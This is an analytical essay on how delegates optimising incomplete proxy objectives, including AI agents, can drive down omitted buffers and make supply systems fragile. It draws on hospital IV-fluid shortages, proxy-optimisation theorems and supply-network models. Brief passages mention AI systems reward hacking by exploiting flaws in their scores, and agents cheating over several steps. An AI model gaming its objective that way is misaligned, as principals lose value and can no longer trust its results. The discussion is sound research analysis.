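# When many optimisers with incomplete objectives make a whole system fragile

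## The claim and its terms

Delegation means having a person or system make a decision on another's behalf. The *principal* is the party whose interests the decision should serve. The *delegate* is the manager, supplier, algorithm or AI agent (a program that pursues a task over many steps with little supervision) that makes the decision. A delegate has to know what counts as doing well, so the principal usually supplies a *proxy*, a measurable objective that stands in for everything the principal wants. A hospital that wants safe, steady, affordable supplies may score its buyer on price alone. The objective is then *incomplete*, and anything of value it leaves out, such as a second supplier or a month of stock, is an *omitted attribute*. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe AI systems in nearly the same words, and relate the gap between what designers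 want and what they manage to specify to the old problem of human contracts.

One bad proxy harms one principal. The larger worry concerns what happens when thousands of principals use similar proxies at once. It runs in four steps:

1. A delegate's objective omits some source of robustness.
2. By optimising the objective, the delegate lowers what it omits.
3. Many delegates do the same, and the effects do not cancel.
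4. The output of the whole system becomes more sensitive to shocks.

Nobody in this account need be careless or dishonest. Each delegation can be sensible for the parties to it.

### A hundred hospitals and two plants

In a hypothetical example, a hundred hospitals need the same intravenous fluid, and two plants make it. Each plant fails in 2% of years, independently of the other. Every hospital delegates purchasing to a buyer, whom it scores on price.

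Suppose fifty hospitals buy from each of the two plants. All hundred lose supply in the same year only if both plants fail, and the chance of that is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04% (one year in 2,500). If one plant then cuts its price and every hospital switches to it, all hundred lose supply whenever that plant fails. That happens one year in fifty, which makes a total loss fifty times as likely as before.

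The hospitals' failures now coincide, but this *correlated failure* doesn't appear in any single hospital's figures. Each hospital runs the same 2% risk as before and pays less, so an auditor who checked the hundred purchasing departments one at a time would find a small improvement in each.

| Arrangement | One hospital's yearly risk | Years in which some hospital runs out | Years in which all run out | Average number without supply |
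|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifty hospitals at each plant | 2% | 3.96% | 0.04% | 2 |
| All at the cheaper plant | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2 |
| Every hospital contracts with both plants | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04 |

Two of these columns do not support the claim on their own. Moving everyone to the cheaper plant makes shortages *rarer*, because only one plant's failures matter, and the average number of hospitals without supply stays at two. If harm simply added up hospital by hospital, the move would do no extra harm on average and would save money. The example therefore also has to assume that harm grows faster than the number of hospitals affected. That seems likely enough. Wosińska and Frank (2023), in *Federal Policies to Address Persistent Generic Drug Shortages*, note that hospitals short of a drug have sometimes sent patients to other hospitals. This works only while other hospitals still have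 the drug.

The arrangement in the last row also costs money, because each plant has to keep enough idle capacity to serve the whole country.

The figures are invented, but similar arrangements exist. Group purchasing organisations negotiate with manufacturers and distributors on behalf of American hospitals, as the FTC (2024), the US competition regulator, explains in a request for public comment on drug shortages. In September 2024 Hurricane Helene flooded a plant in North Cove, North Carolina, owned by the manufacturer Baxter. The plant made 60% of the country's intravenous fluid, about 1.5 million bags a day, according to *Supply Chain Updates Following Temporary Closure of Baxter’s Plant in North Carolina* (2024), a bulletin from the American Hospital Association (AHA). The Virginia Department of Health's *Baxter Manufacturing Updates* (2024) reports that Baxter cut its customers' allocations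 in line with their past orders. Axios' *Hurricane sends new shudders through health supply chain* (2024) listed dialysis among the basic treatments at risk. The flood confirms that in a concentrated market, trouble at one plant can affect the whole system. It doesn't show why the market had concentrated. Buyers seeking the lowest price may be one cause, and the economies of making heavy bags of fluid in one huge factory may be another.

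### Fragility, low output and variance

*Fragility* is high sensitivity of a system's total output to a small shock. *Robustness* is the ability to keep working through the shock, and *resilience* is the ability to recover afterwards. Supply from Baxter's North Cove plant was fairly resilient but not robust. Baxter had to ration, but it told customers in *U.S. IV Products* (2025) that by mid-January 2025, three and a half months after the flood, it had restarted nine of ten production lines and more than 85% of the plant's capacity. Many authors blur the distinction between robustness and resilience, so it is worth checking which one they mean by "resilience".

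Taleb and Douady (2012) give the most exact general definition of fragility in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*. Their standard example is a coffee cup, which survives any number of light knocks but breaks in a single fall. They choose a reference level Ω and a lower threshold K, below which outcomes are seriously harmful. Let *s* be the average shortfall below Ω, and let ξ be the part of it that comes from outcomes below K. Fragility is then ∂ξ/∂*s*, or how much the shortfall from outcomes below K grows when the total shortfall grows slightly.

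This definition applies to the hospitals if Ω is set at full supply and only years in which no hospital has any fluid count as disastrous. If each plant fails with probability *p*, the average shortfall is 100*p* hospitals under either single-supplier arrangement. Total losses contribute 100*p*² to that average when the hospitals split and 100*p* when they all use one plant. The sensitivity of this contribution to the average shortfall is therefore 2*p*, or 0.04, under the split and 1 under concentration, so the concentrated system is twenty-five times as fragile for the same average output.

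Variance is much less sensitive to the same change. The standard deviation of the number of hospitals without supply rises from about 10 to 14. Variance can also be higher in a system with less risk of total loss. A system that supplies either 70 or 100 hospitals each year, with equal probability, has a standard deviation of 15, higher than either arrangement, but never comes near a total loss. Its average output is lower, 85 against 98, but one could reasonably prefer it if a total loss is bad enough.

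Low output is also different from fragility. *Supply Network Formation and Fragility* (Elliott, Golub and Leduc, 2020) models an economy of firms that need one another's parts, and calls it fragile if an arbitrarily small weakening of every supply link brings production close to zero. In the same model, some economies are so unproductive that no firm invests in its links at all. These produce almost nothing both before and after the shock, so they are poor but not fragile. The formal definition considers only production after the shock, so excluding them requires the added condition that there was some production beforehand. Evidence that a practice lowers average output is therefore not evidence that it creates fragility, and a practice that raises average output may still create it.

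The word "small" is also ambiguous. In the model of Elliott and colleagues, the shock is slight but hits everything. For example, credit tightens and every supplier becomes a little less likely to deliver. At North Cove, the shock was severe but confined to one place. A *common shock* is a disturbance that hits many parts of a system at once, so whether an event qualifies depends on which parts one counts. The flood hit only one maker of intravenous fluid, but it was a common shock to hospitals because it affected many of them at once.

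*Working With Convex Responses* (2022), a later restatement of the definition, limits the risk of ruin to systems that are fragile in the far tail. Under this definition, a system may be locally fragile, and suffer from ordinary variation, with no risk of total failure.

### Two ways an objective can be incomplete

In the last row of the table, every hospital holds contracts with both plants. A buyer scored only on price will drop the more expensive contract. This raises the hospital's own risk from 0.04% to 2%, and if the hospital valued the back-up more than the saving, it is worse off by its own standards. The cause is the *agency gap*, the difference between what the principal wants and what the principal scores the delegate on. A better score closes the gap, but the gap may take a while to notice because a plant that fails once in fifty years leaves most buyers with no failures on their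 record.

The move from the first row to the second involves no agency gap, because the buyer obtained a lower price at the same risk, which is what the hospital would have chosen for itself. The harm falls on the other hospitals, each of which has lost a neighbour that would still have had fluid in a bad year. This is an *externality*, a harm or benefit that falls on others and so does not count for the decider. Even a delegate that serves its principal perfectly produces it, and a more faithful delegate may produce it faster. Rewriting one buyer's score accomplishes little, because the hospital itself has no reason to want the rewrite. The remedy has to apply to the hospitals jointly, through a rule, a payment or a shared stock.

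The external part of the cost can be much larger than the part a hospital bears. Wosińska and Frank argue that hospitals buy generic injectable drugs mainly on price because they can't observe quality and don't bear the full burden of harm to patients. They cite an unpublished government estimate that a single shortage of norepinephrine, a drug for dangerously low blood pressure, cost society $13.7 billion in 2011 through extra deaths, or more than $2 million for each hospital in the country. The extra labour that *all* shortages impose in a year comes to about $66,000 per hospital, or 0.05% of an average budget. The estimate for deaths is uncertain because it depends on a conventional monetary value for a human life, and the labour figure leaves out costs that are harder to count, such as staff burnout. But the first is about thirty times the second, so a large gap would probably remain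 even if both were considerably wrong.

Those deaths count as an externality if the hospital is the principal, because the people who die are outsiders. If the patient is the principal, the hospital is a delegate with an incomplete objective, and the deaths count as part of an agency gap. Real chains of delegation have several such layers, and much confusion about externalities and agency gaps comes from switching between layers mid-argument.

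Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, puts the externality in general form. A firm can lose no more than its own existence, so it pays for less protection than everyone who depends on it would want, and the robustness of the whole is underfunded as public goods usually are. (His further hypothesis, that continued technological development makes a shock big enough for complete collapse nearly certain, needs a great deal more than this.)

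### Where the chain can break

The four steps are separate claims, and the drug market offers a way for most of them to fail.

The parties disagree about the facts behind the first step. FDA's *Drug Shortages* (2019), the report of a task force that the US drug regulator chaired, says purchasers know little about which plant made a given drug, so the market cannot reward a manufacturer for back-up capacity. Brookings' *Drug shortages* (2024), a policy guide, says much of the information exists, but hospitals don't use it because they are reluctant to pay more than the lowest price. The AAMC, which represents American medical schools and teaching hospitals, told the government that purchasing organisations can evaluate a manufacturer's reliability and stability of supply. If they do so and act on it, the objective omits nothing and the argument fails at this step. But an organisation that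 can evaluate reliability may still be unwilling to pay for it, and the FDA task force heard of contracts that let a purchasing organisation leave as soon as a competitor offers a lower price. The AAMC's members are also customers of those organisations. On balance, the evidence favours the first step, though the task force itself asked for a more systematic study of the contracts.

Step two fails when the omitted attribute serves the objective. Makers of branded injectable drugs pursue profit as keenly as makers of generic ones, but their margins are high, so each week of lost sales costs them a lot. Brookings finds that they have more reason to invest in quality and keep spare capacity. Their shortages tend to end sooner. Manheim gives fault-tolerant distributed computing as another case in which efficiency and robustness arguably rise together. A fall in the omitted attribute also need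 not be a loss, since some spare capacity is waste. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under stated conditions, optimisation drives every attribute outside the proxy to its minimum, but they add that this "may not even be suboptimal".

The invented hospitals can illustrate the third step. If transport is so expensive that the nearest plant is always the cheapest, buyers with identical scores in different places will choose different plants, and the chance of a total loss stays at 0.04%. A shared objective produces a shared choice only if the delegates also face much the same prices and options.

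Step four can fail even when price pressure is widespread. Brookings observes that generic tablets and capsules face similar price pressure to generic injectables but are less prone to shortage. They are simpler to make, more firms make them, and production lines can switch between products and speed up quickly. These are *buffers*, meaning capacity or stock beyond what normal operation needs, and they absorb a shock before it reaches patients. But most drug shortages last more than a year, and a reserve large enough to cover a whole shortage would be prohibitively expensive.

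### What each kind of evidence can test

The four steps can fail separately, so evidence for one is not evidence for the rest, and no single method tests all four equally well. A theorem shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, for instance that step two follows from step one when resources are limited, but checking whether an actual hospital or bank meets those assumptions requires other methods. Simulations can test steps three and four in systems too complex for algebra, but the results depend on rules the programmer chose. In experiments with people or AI agents, researchers can change the objective and hold the rest fixed. This makes experiments the best test of cause in the first two steps, although the groups are small and the stakes usually low.

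Statistics on firms can show whether companies with thinner buffers lost more when a real shock came. They mostly measure what a firm did to itself, so they are better evidence about the agency gap than about the externality. Researchers can use case histories to trace all four steps through one system, but historians pick systems that failed. Researchers who observe software and AI models in use can count how many users depend on the same component, which is the third step, and an occasional outage provides some evidence about the fourth. An extrapolation to the collapse of civilisation cannot be checked against any observed case, and it can be no more certain than its least certain premise.

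## Theory: one delegate with an incomplete objective

The second step of the argument is that a delegate optimising an incomplete objective lowers whatever the objective omits. Economists and AI researchers have short proofs of versions of this claim for one principal and one delegate. Most of the disagreement is about what the proofs' assumptions exclude and whether the principal ends up worse off than before it delegated.

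The general pattern is called Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents that are part of the world they act on, distinguishes four mechanisms behind it, which tend to appear one after another as optimisation grows stronger. In the regressional form, picking the highest score partly selects for luck. In the causal form, the measure and the goal only share a cause, so raising the measure does nothing for the goal. In the extremal form, a relation that held over the ordinary range breaks down far outside it. In the adversarial form, somebody games the measure. The theorems below rest on the simpler fact that resources are limited, so what a delegate uses for one thing it can't use for another.

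### Why an omitted attribute falls to its minimum

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the world by *L* numbers, one for each attribute the principal cares about. For a hospital these might be money saved, weeks of stock and the number of suppliers under contract. A complete set of values is a state, *s*. The model has five parts:

- The true value *U*(*s*) is continuous and rises whenever any attribute rises.
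- A state is feasible only if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where *C* reflects the resources the state uses up. *C* is continuous and also rises with every attribute, so more of anything costs something.
- Each attribute has a lower bound. Stock, for example, can't fall below zero.
- The proxy is a continuous function of only *J* attributes, with *J* smaller than *L*, and it rises with each of them.
- The delegate moves the state gradually, through feasible states, until the proxy is as high as the constraints allow. The route is otherwise open.

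Their Theorem 1 is that if the state settles down, every omitted attribute settles at its lower bound. Suppose a hospital scores its buyer only on money saved, and the buyer has settled on a state that still includes a week of stock. Running the stock down by a day frees some resources, because *C* rises strictly with stock. Since *C* is continuous, the buyer can use these to save slightly more money without breaking the constraint. The score ignores the lost stock, so it goes up. This contradicts the assumption that the buyer had finished optimising. The same reasoning works for any omitted attribute above its minimum.

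The paper's example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose no attribute can go below zero, revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being start at 7 each, for a total of 16. The system then shifts resources evenly towards revenue and engagement. The proxy rises throughout, but the total peaks at 20, when all four attributes are at 5, and then falls to about 14.1, when revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each and the other two are at zero.

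If *C* rises with every attribute, any feasible state stays feasible when one attribute drops and the rest stay where they are, as long as that attribute doesn't fall below its lower bound. This assumption rules out cases where keeping up one attribute requires keeping up another. For example, a factory that stops oiling its machines can't keep up the same output for long, so a manager scored on output alone will oil them. Makers of branded injectable drugs have a similar reason to keep spare capacity. In cases like these, efficiency and robustness go together up to a point. The delegate keeps the omitted attribute at the level that serves the proxy and cuts anything beyond it, but the principal may well have wanted more.

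### When the principal ends up worse off

Theorem 1 shows where the omitted attributes end up but not how much value the principal loses as a result. If the principal barely cares about them, the trade may be a good one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 2 sets out when the loss has no limit. This depends on compactness, which means that for every level of value *u*, the states that satisfy *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and are worth at least *u* form a closed and bounded set. Moving far enough in any direction then leads to states that are either infeasible or worth less than *u*. Diminishing returns are roughly enough for compactness. Under one further mild condition on costs, it holds if the attributes contribute separately to both value and cost, and the value gained from spending one more unit of resources on an attribute shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows.

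The theorem is that compactness is equivalent to the following condition. For every level *u*, every proxy of the kind above and every omitted attribute, there is a threshold such that if the attribute's lower bound is below that threshold, optimisation eventually brings true value down to *u* or less.

Compactness ensures that, among the feasible states with true value of at least *u*, one has the highest proxy score. If the omitted attribute is still above its lower bound in that state, the delegate can reduce it further and use the freed resources to raise the proxy score above this maximum. Any state with a score above the maximum must have true value below *u*, whichever optimisation method the delegate uses.

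Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts Theorem 1 but raises two objections to compactness as an account of when proxies fail. One is that the harm depends on how low the lower bounds are. His example has two attributes, happiness *x* and beauty *y*. True value is *x* + *y*, the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and neither attribute can go below zero. True value is highest, at about 6.64, when *x* and *y* are both about 3.32. If the proxy is *x* alone, the delegate lowers *y* to 0, which leaves 19 for 2ˣ because 2⁰ = 1. Then *x* is log₂ 19, or about 4.25, and so is true value.

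Whether that is a loss depends on the starting point. True value falls from 6 to 4.25 when starting at (3, 3), but rises from 4 to 4.25 when starting at (2, 2). Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't explain the difference.

The lower bound matters just as much. If *y* could go down to −10, the delegate would gain almost nothing more in *x*, which can never exceed log₂ 20, or about 4.32, and true value would end near −5.7. Even the gain from starting at (2, 2) becomes a loss once the bound is below about −0.26. Many attributes have natural floors; a hospital's stock, for example, can't fall below zero. The practical harm then depends on how bad it is to be at the floor, which Theorem 2 does not establish.

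Neth also objects that compactness excludes any true value that has a lower bound. If no state is worth less than some amount, then the set of allowed states worth at least any smaller amount includes everything the resource constraint allows. That set is unbounded, because attributes can keep getting lower. To illustrate, he replaces *x* + *y* with a function that ranks states the same way but only takes values between 0 and 1. The delegate makes the same choices and still ends up far from the best state, but compactness fails. Whether this matters depends partly on what one wants to prove, since Theorem 2 requires value to fall without limit, which is impossible if it has a lower bound. But a hospital's losses are limited, so the condition excludes hospitals and isn't much use for explaining their shortages.

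He proposes two conditions instead:

- **Minimal Balance**: in every feasible state that maximises true value, at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum.
- **Actual Balance**: some omitted attribute is above its minimum at the start, and every feasible state in which that attribute is at its minimum is worth less than the start.

Together with Theorem 1, Minimal Balance implies that the delegate misses the best state, and Actual Balance implies that it ends in a worse state than it started in. In the example, Minimal Balance holds from both starting points. States with *y* at zero are worth at most 4.25, so Actual Balance holds from (3, 3), which is worth more than that, and fails from (2, 2), which is not.

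Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. It adds to Theorem 1 only the judgment that no feasible gain could make up for having none of this attribute. But a principal can make that judgment. A hospital, for example, can ask whether any feasible saving would compensate for having no reserve at all. The answer is surely no for intravenous fluid, but it may be yes for a drug with three good substitutes. Actual Balance also requires only a ranking of states from better to worse, whereas compactness depends on the numerical scale.

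The theorems describe the state in which optimisation ends, but not how fast the decline happens. A buyer who reviews the contract every two years may never get near that state.

### Objectives that are nearly right

One might hope to escape by writing a better objective. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, ask how good it would have to be. (Their title uses "fragility" for a large loss of value after a small error in the objective, which is different from a large loss of output after a small shock.)

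In their simplest model, the world has finitely many states, each with a true value between 0 and 1. The designers run a test that guarantees the delegate's values differ from theirs in at most a share β of the states. A proxy is catastrophic if unlimited optimisation of it, by any method, brings true value down to that of the worst state. If no state has a true value of 1 and the states are not all equally good, a catastrophic proxy can pass the test whenever β allows disagreement about even one state. One such proxy matches the true values everywhere except in the worst state, which it scores as 1, higher than any other state.

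In one example, an AI agent controls two switches at a railway junction. The outcome is worth 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 if only one turns, depending on which, and 0 if both turn, because they crash. A proxy that gives the crash a score of 1.0 but is otherwise correct is right about three of the four settings. With ten switches there would be 1,024 settings, and a proxy that was wrong about only one of them would meet even a guarantee of 99.9% agreement, since one setting is slightly less than 0.1% of the total.

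A catastrophic proxy has to mark down every perfect state as well as promote the worst one. If true value takes at least three levels, the proxy must therefore disagree with it in at least one more state than there are perfect states. This means that a principal who would be fully content with many different outcomes can tolerate more error. In a continuous world, however, no test is strict enough, because the proxy can have a spike at the worst state so thin that the test almost never samples it.

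A delegate's proxy objective may include every attribute that the principal values but weigh them differently. Cross and colleagues show that when the feasible states are bounded, any state on the frontier, where one attribute can rise only if another falls, is the best one under some such proxy. In their hypothetical example, a restaurant agent cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but sacrifices satisfaction completely.

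In Neth's example, a delegate that maximises 19*x* + *y* drives *y* to zero, just as if the proxy had omitted it. But one that maximises 2*x* + *y* ends with a true value of 6.47, against a best possible 6.64, so doubling the weight on *x* loses the principal less than 3%. Including an attribute in the proxy, even with a fairly inaccurate weight, can therefore prevent most of the loss from omitting it, at least where returns diminish as quickly as they do here.

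Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic proxies exist, but they say clearly that they have not shown how likely such proxies are. That would require a distribution over the proxies that training might produce, which they don't have. They also describe the proxy with the thin spike as unnatural. Nobody would knowingly give a buyer a score that treats one particular disaster as ideal. But a strong optimiser searches for high scores, so if it can reach an error of this sort, it is likely to end up there. The result is therefore a reason not to treat a test of average agreement as a guarantee.

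### Effort that a principal can't measure

In the models so far, the principal sets a proxy and the delegate pursues it as far as possible. An employer can also choose how strongly to reward the proxy. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study a worker who divides effort between tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Extra effort on one task makes effort on the others more tiring. The worker will do a reasonable amount of work without any bonus, and is willing to divide it as the employer asks.

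They take the case of a building contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the job finishes on time but not the contractor's attention to detail, and the job is worthless without it. On a fixed fee, the contractor works for as long as it isn't a burden and divides the hours between speed and detail as the homeowner likes. Any bonus for speed makes an hour of hurrying worth more to the contractor than an hour spent on detail. Both take the same effort, so the contractor puts all of it into hurrying. The best bonus is therefore zero, even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk.

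That case is extreme because the two kinds of effort are perfect substitutes. When the worker puts some effort into both tasks and the employer can measure only task 1, the best rate of pay per unit of measured performance is

α = (B₁ − B₂c₁₂/c₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(c₁₁ − c₁₂²/c₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on each task is worth to the employer, r is the worker's aversion to risk, and σ² is the noise in the measurement. c₁₁ and c₂₂ reflect how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it, and c₁₂ is how much effort on one task adds to the burden of the other. If measurement is exact and B₁ and B₂ both equal 1, the best rate is 1 − c₁₂/c₂₂. This is 1 when the tasks don't interact, 0.5 when they compete and c₁₂ is half of c₂₂, and 1.5 when they help each other to the same extent, so that c₁₂ is −c₂₂/2. So the employer should reward the measured task more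 strongly when work on it also makes the unmeasured task easier.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's second application is close to the subject of buffers. A worker uses a machine to produce output, which the employer can measure, and also looks after the machine, whose condition the employer can't measure. If the firm owns the machine and both activities matter enough, a fixed wage is best, because any reward for output leads the worker to neglect maintenance. If the worker owns the machine, strong rewards for output are safe, because the worker bears the loss from neglect. Holmstrom and Milgrom point to fast-food chains, where franchisees kept at least 90% of sales after royalties while managers of very similar company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentives. That pattern could have other explanations. A factory experiment, described below with the other experiments, tests more directly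 whether workers shift their effort.

This weakens the general claim somewhat, because an incomplete objective does much less harm if the principal attaches only a weak reward to it. Many principals seem to know this already, since plain salaries are common. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the multitask result to AI systems that exploit flaws in their scores. Weakening the reward may not work as well for these systems. A fixed wage works because the worker will do a fair amount of unrewarded work on request, and whether an AI system does the same depends on how its developers trained it.

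### Remedies and what they require

The simplest remedy in the model is to forbid the delegate to change anything the proxy omits. Every gain in the proxy is then a gain in true value, provided the proxy weighs its own attributes correctly. In Neth's example this does very well:

| Start (*x*, *y*) | True value at the start | After maximising *x* freely | After maximising *x* with *y* held fixed | Best possible |
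|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 4.25 | 6.58 | 6.64 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4.25 | 6 | 6.64 |

Even from (2, 2), where free optimisation leaves the principal slightly better off, most of the possible gain is lost. If *y* is held at 2, the delegate can still raise *x* from 2 to 4. Without that limit, it raises *x* by another 0.25 and lowers *y* by 2. A rule that a hospital's stock may not fall below its present level works in the same way as holding *y* fixed. But somebody has to think of stock to write that rule, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that it is hard to make an AI system leave alone a large and unknown set of attributes.

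The principal can also revise the proxy as the delegate works. At each step the principal puts into the proxy the attributes that currently yield the most value for the resources they use, lets the delegate work briefly, and then chooses again. Improvement is guaranteed until the most valuable attributes are equally worth adding to, provided that the delegate changes the world slowly compared with the principal's reactions and wastes nothing, so that whatever it takes from omitted attributes goes into the proxy. Without the condition on waste, the delegate might destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the principal's only guarantee is to switch it off at once. If the delegate also holds omitted attributes fixed, and the proxy always contains the attributes currently most and least worth adding to, the process converges to the best feasible state.

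Neth replies that to choose the right attributes at each step, the principal must be able to measure every attribute and know what a change in it is worth, and a principal who can do that hardly needs a proxy. He prefers a more modest rule, which is to stop when things get worse and look for a better proxy. The principal then only has to know whether true value is going up or down. He adds that even this is hard when effects arrive late or when something else is making things worse at the same time.

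It is harder still for a buffer, because losing one causes no visible harm until a shock that it would have absorbed. In the hospital example, a plant failed in 2% of years, so a hospital that had dropped its back-up supplier would have about an 82% chance of seeing no failure in the following ten years. If it saw none, it would carry on under the rule for the whole period.

Other proposals limit how hard the delegate optimises. A *quantilizer* starts from a set of actions that people regard as acceptable, such as the contracts that competent buyers usually sign. It ranks them by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction *q*, rather than taking the best. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the design. The abstract in MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an AI system with an objective that rewards making money on the stock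 market but ignores whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the original set. If one competent buyer in a thousand would sign some disastrous contract, a quantilizer with *q* at 10% signs it at most one time in a hundred.

Even with this guarantee, a 1% risk of disaster in each decision adds up to a 63% chance of at least one disaster over a hundred independent decisions. The bound is also only as good as the original set, and *Embedded Agency* leaves open where a trustworthy set would come from. A quantilizer protects against actions that are rare among careful people, but thin buffers may not be rare. If 40% of existing contracts already lack a back-up supplier, and these are the cheapest, then every contract in the cheapest tenth lacks one too. The bound allows this because ten times 40% is more than 100%.

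Cross and colleagues favour designs of this kind. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, likewise argue for limiting the optimisation of general-purpose AI, because nobody can locate in advance the point where more of it starts to do harm. They add that limited data and models and imperfect training would stop a system from pursuing even a perfectly written objective exactly. If nobody can locate the point where harm starts, however, developers would have to set the limit conservatively and accept worse performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects the loss of performance to be significant and doubts that weaker optimisation will be a good enough safeguard to justify it.

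The same document discusses a narrower limit, on how far ahead the delegate optimises, and cites experiments in which short-sighted training combined with approval feedback prevented AI agents from cheating over several steps. This limit may help against elaborate schemes, but it could well shrink buffers further. Stock costs money now and pays off only later, so a short-sighted delegate has even less reason to keep any unless the approval feedback rewards it for doing so.

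Weaker rewards also get the principal less of whatever was being measured. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest avoiding some of this loss by splitting the job. One worker does the tasks that are easy to measure and receives strong incentives, and another does the rest with weaker ones. A hospital could score a buyer on price and pay someone else a salary to look after reserves. This works only if the buyer can't save money by running down the reserves.

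### From lost value to fragility

All these results concern value that the principal loses. They imply fragility only when the omitted attribute is a buffer. For example, a recommendation system that minimises content diversity leaves its users worse off in ordinary conditions, but nothing in the model makes the system more likely to break down.

Stock, by contrast, affects patients only when supply is interrupted. If a hospital holds *m* days of stock and its supply stops for *d* days, it goes without for *d* − *m* days, or not at all if *m* is at least *d*. With thirty days of stock, a ten-day interruption has no effect on patients. If the buyer's score omits stock and Theorem 1 applies, *m* goes to zero, and the same interruption leaves the hospital without supply for ten days. In a year with no interruption, the hospital without stock treats as many patients as the one with thirty days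 of stock and spends less. The theorem does not include this property of stock, so it does not imply fragility on its own. Including a buffer in the objective may not prevent fragility either if the delegate sizes it only for the shocks it expects, a problem studied in simulations of such designs.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has no shocks or uncertainty. Neth sketches how to add uncertainty by letting each attribute stand for an expected value, and observes that this leaves out correlations between attributes. That omission is serious here, because a model that tracks only each hospital's expected supply treats a hundred hospitals split between two plants the same as a hundred hospitals all buying from one, although the risk of a total loss is very different. A theorem about one delegate also can't show whether the losses of many delegates cancel out or reinforce one another, since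 that depends on how the delegates are connected and whether they make the same choice.

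## Theory: many firms that depend on one another

When a firm can't deliver, its customers may have to stop work too, and so may their customers. One firm's spending on reliability therefore affects many others that have no say in it. Elliott and colleagues work out how reliable a supply network becomes when every firm chooses its own spending. Their basic model has no agency gap, because each firm decides for itself and pursues its own profit. The network can still end up at a point where a slight weakening of every link stops production.

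### How a slight weakening stops production

The model has five parts:

- Each product needs *m* essential inputs. An aircraft maker needs engines and navigation systems, for example, and can't buy them off the shelf.
- For each input, a firm has *n* potential suppliers.
- Each link to a potential supplier works with probability *x*, independently of the other links. It may fail because of a strike, a late shipment or a misunderstood order.
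- A firm can produce only if, for every input, it has a working link to at least one supplier that can itself produce.
- Those suppliers need inputs in turn, and so on through many layers. The chain ends at firms that need no tailored inputs and always produce.

Let *r* be the share of suppliers in one layer that can produce. A given supplier delivers with probability *xr*, since it must be producing and the link must work. All *n* suppliers of an input fail to deliver with probability (1 − *xr*)ⁿ. The chance that a firm in the next layer obtains all *m* inputs is therefore

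(1 − (1 − *xr*)ⁿ)ᵐ.

This is also the share of that layer's firms that can produce. The calculation starts from *r* = 1 at the end of the chain and applies the formula once per layer. In a very deep chain, the share settles at the largest *r* that the formula leaves unchanged.

Suppose every firm needs two inputs and has two potential suppliers for each. If *u* = *xr*, any nonzero solution must satisfy *x* = 1/(*u*(2 − *u*)²). The right-hand side reaches its minimum of 27/32, or about 0.844, when *u* is 2/3. About 90% of firms produce at *x* = 0.86, and 64/81 of them, or 79%, produce at *x* = 27/32. Below *x* = 27/32 the only solution is zero, so the share of firms producing drops from 79% straight to zero. Elliott and colleagues call this discontinuity a *precipice*.

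The precipice exists because firms need several inputs at once. Suppose only 1% of suppliers can produce and links work 86% of the time. A firm with two potential suppliers for each input has a 1.7% chance of obtaining one input, but only a 0.03% chance of obtaining two. Once production is low, each further layer makes it much lower. With a single essential input (*m* = 1) and two suppliers, the share of firms that can produce is (2*x* − 1)/*x*², which falls continuously, though steeply near the end, from 56% at *x* = 0.6 to 8% at 0.51 and zero at 0.5.

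In the example, adding a third potential supplier for each input lowers the threshold from 0.844 to about 0.65, while adding a third essential input raises it to about 0.90. If each input has only one supplier, a firm ten layers deep that needs two inputs at each step depends on 2,046 links, all of which must work. Even if each link works 99% of the time, the chance that they all do is roughly one in a billion.

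The sudden drop also depends on the chain being very deep. Elliott and colleagues cite a report that Toyota, after the 2011 earthquake in Japan, mapped its suppliers as far as the tenth level and identified 400,000 items. Ten layers are therefore realistic for a complex product, and the formula gives these shares for the case of two inputs and two suppliers:

| Chance that a link works | Firms producing after ten layers | Firms producing in a very deep chain |
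|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 97% | 97% |
| 0.86 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.84 | 83% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 42% | 0% |

At 0.84, production comes close to zero only with more than fifty layers. With ten layers, the fall from 0.86 to 0.84 lowers production by seven percentage points, and a fall to 0.80 removes more than half of it. Elliott and colleagues say that realistic chains keep the main features of the very deep case. That seems right for moderate shocks, but production in a real network falls steeply rather than discontinuously, as it does in the theorem.

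The precipice also requires that buyers can't switch suppliers quickly. If each firm could order from suppliers that are currently producing, as in a well-functioning *spot market* (a market for immediate delivery), the share of firms producing would be (1 − (1 − *x*)²)². That share is 96% at *x* = 0.86 and 95% at *x* = 0.84, and there is no precipice at any value of *x*.

In this model, only a common shock changes total output, because there are so many firms that failures of individual links average out. Steady output over many years is therefore not evidence that a network is far from the point of collapse.

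### Why firms stop at the edge

So far *x* has been a given number. In the full model, each firm starts from a baseline that reflects such things as the quality of the courts, and can pay to make its own links stronger. It might visit suppliers, query odd instructions or look for additional partners. Its expected profit is

*P* · *g*(*r*) − *c*(*y*)/κ.

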